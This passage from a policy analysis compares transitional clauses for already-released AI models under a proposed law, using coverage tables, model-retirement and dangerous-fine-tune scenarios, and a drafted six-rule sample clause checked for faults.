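The $50 million for retrofitting the older closed model is the least worthwhile spending in the table. The model accounts for 12% of use when it has to comply under the combination, and 3% two years later. Its developer might well withdraw it at month 12 instead of retrofitting it. If its customers moved to regulated models, coverage would stay the same and the total retrofit cost would fall to $70 million.

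### If the closed models retire after a year

Some developers now retire models about a year after release. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 after 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14, according to its *Model deprecations*. The company promises only that it will not retire its newest models sooner than about a year after release.

Suppose the developers of the flagship and the older closed model withdraw both models at month 12, just before any duty would apply, and all their customers move to regulated models. The table shows use just after the withdrawal.

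| Clause | Use covered at 12 months | At 24 months | At 36 months | Total retrofit cost | Existing models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | 77% | 81% | 85% | $0 | Open-weight model and fine-tune |
| 24-month deadline | 77% | 100% | 100% | $30 million | The same two until month 24 |
| Trigger at 10% of use | 95% | 95% | 95% | $25 million | Fine-tune |
| Annual reassessment with reopeners | 77% | 95% | 95% | $25 million | Fine-tune |
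| Combination | 95% | 100% | 100% | $30 million | Fine-tune until month 24 |

At month 24, the deadline now adds 19 rather than 40 percentage points of coverage compared with no end date. All 19 points come from the open-weight model and the fine-tune, so the deadline would be unnecessary in a market made up only of closed models like the other two.

It would also be free, because nobody has to retrofit a retired model, and it would cover any model whose developer changed its plans. A thread title on the OpenAI Developer Community forum gives 14 January 2027 as GPT-4o's shutdown date, which would be 32 months after its release and 11 months after it left ChatGPT.

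A model can also remain available after its developer retires it. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates itself, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own. A regulator should treat a model as retired only when the last authorised host has stopped serving it.

The results also depend on the assumption about where customers go. If customers with 10% of total use moved to the open-weight model rather than a regulated one, month-12 coverage under the option with no end date would be 67% instead of 77%.

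### A severe risk in the fine-tune

The next case uses the original market, where nobody retires a model early. Six months after the law takes effect, researchers show that the fine-tune gives beginners substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the regulator confirms it. The expected harm is $4 million for each month the model stays in service unprotected. The $5 million retrofit would remove the danger.

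| Clause | When the fine-tune's exemption ends | Expected harm from discovery to month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | Never | $120 million |
| 24-month deadline | Month 24 | $72 million |
| Trigger at 10% of use | Never, at 5% of use | $120 million |
| Annual reassessment with reopeners | Month 9 | $12 million |
| Combination | Month 9 | $12 million |

The trigger covers 95% of use but not the most dangerous model in the market, which is a fine-tune. Lowering the trigger to 5% would cover this fine-tune but not another with 4% of use. Counting all versions of a model together wouldn't cover it either, because it comes from an old model with almost no other users. If it came from the open-weight model in the table, the two would together have 25% of use and the trigger would cover both.

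Most of the benefit of annual reassessment here comes from the reopener. Without it, the regulator would wait for the month-12 review and then give the developer six months to comply, and the expected harm would be $48 million.

A reopener is useful only if someone looks for the danger. At the cost of $200,000 per model given earlier, the regulator could screen all four existing models for $800,000, much less than any of the retrofit bills.

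### A sample clause

The combination could read as follows. "The full duties" are those that apply to new models.

> 1. An existing model is one that its developer first released before 1 July 2027. Releasing a model means offering it, or its weights, to anyone outside the company for a purpose other than testing.
> 2. From 1 July 2029, nobody may offer an existing model unless it meets the full duties. This date applies to every copy, whoever offers it and whatever its name.
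> 3. The regulator must measure each existing model's share of the tokens served by all models under this law, for every January to June and July to December, starting with January to June 2027. It must count all versions and hosts of a model together and publish the shares within 30 days of the end of each period. A model with a share of at least 10% must meet the full duties within 12 months of the end of that period, or by the date in rule 2 if that is sooner.
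> 4. The regulator must screen every existing model by 1 January 2028, using a danger test that it has published. If it misses that date, the developer must have an approved evaluator do the screening within 60 days. If the regulator confirms at any time that a model fails the test, nobody may offer the model after 90 days unless the regulator has certified in writing that the danger is fixed. The regulator may suspend the model sooner.
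> 5. A change to an existing model ends its exemption at once if it adds a tool or an intended use, or raises the model's danger-test score more than 5% above that of the 1 July 2027 version, a copy of which the developer must keep for comparison. No other change affects the exemption.
> 6. The regulator may extend a deadline under rule 2 or 3 once, by up to six months, for named customers whom withdrawal would endanger. The developer must apply at least 120 days before the deadline. If the regulator has not decided by the deadline, the developer may serve only those customers, for 60 more days.

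### Checking the clause for six faults

The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer can do that many times, for example each time it signs up another cloud company, and the bill doesn't specify which time counts as the start. The word "first" in rule 1 avoids this problem. A developer could still qualify under rule 1 by selling to a single customer on 30 June 2027, but moving the cut-off back to the day the bill was published would prevent most of that.

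Rule 2 lets identical later copies share the exemption, as the EU does for high-risk systems, but under Rule 2 the exemption ends for all copies on the same day. A host that starts offering the open-weight model in June 2029 is therefore exempt for at most one month.

The House bill might discourage safety updates because it counts some new features as substantial modifications, and a developer might worry that even a new filter would count. Rule 5 lets the developer add filters or retrain the model to refuse more requests, as long as the change adds no tool or use and the danger score stays within the limit. A safety update that pushed the score over the limit would still end the exemption, so the developer would probably choose a filter instead.

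Rule 3 sets a measurable threshold because it specifies the unit, the period and who does the counting. Developers can't work out their own shares without their rivals' figures, so the regulator has to publish the shares. The law would also have to make every host report its token counts. Rule 4 is weaker here because it relies on a danger test that may not exist yet. The drafter should set a date for publishing the test and its pass mark, and name an existing test to use if the regulator misses that date.

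**Automatic extension.** Rule 6 includes an automatic extension of 60 days for named customers. Without it, a hospital could lose a model it depends on because the regulator was slow. A developer gains little from the extension because it is short and excludes everyone else. The wording of the deadline also matters. Article 111, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, requires providers of older general-purpose models to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by August 2027. A provider could argue that it only had to be working on compliance by then. The argument would probably fail, but the wording "must meet the full duties" rules it out.

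**No consequence for a late review.** If the regulator is late with the screening, the developer must arrange and pay for it. If the regulator is late in deciding on an extension, most customers lose the model on the original date. After a failed danger test, the model must leave the market on day 90, even if the developer has fixed it and is waiting for the regulator to check. This is harsh on a developer who acted quickly, and a drafter could soften it by requiring the regulator to check a claimed fix within 14 days. The model should still stay off the market until the regulator has checked the fix.
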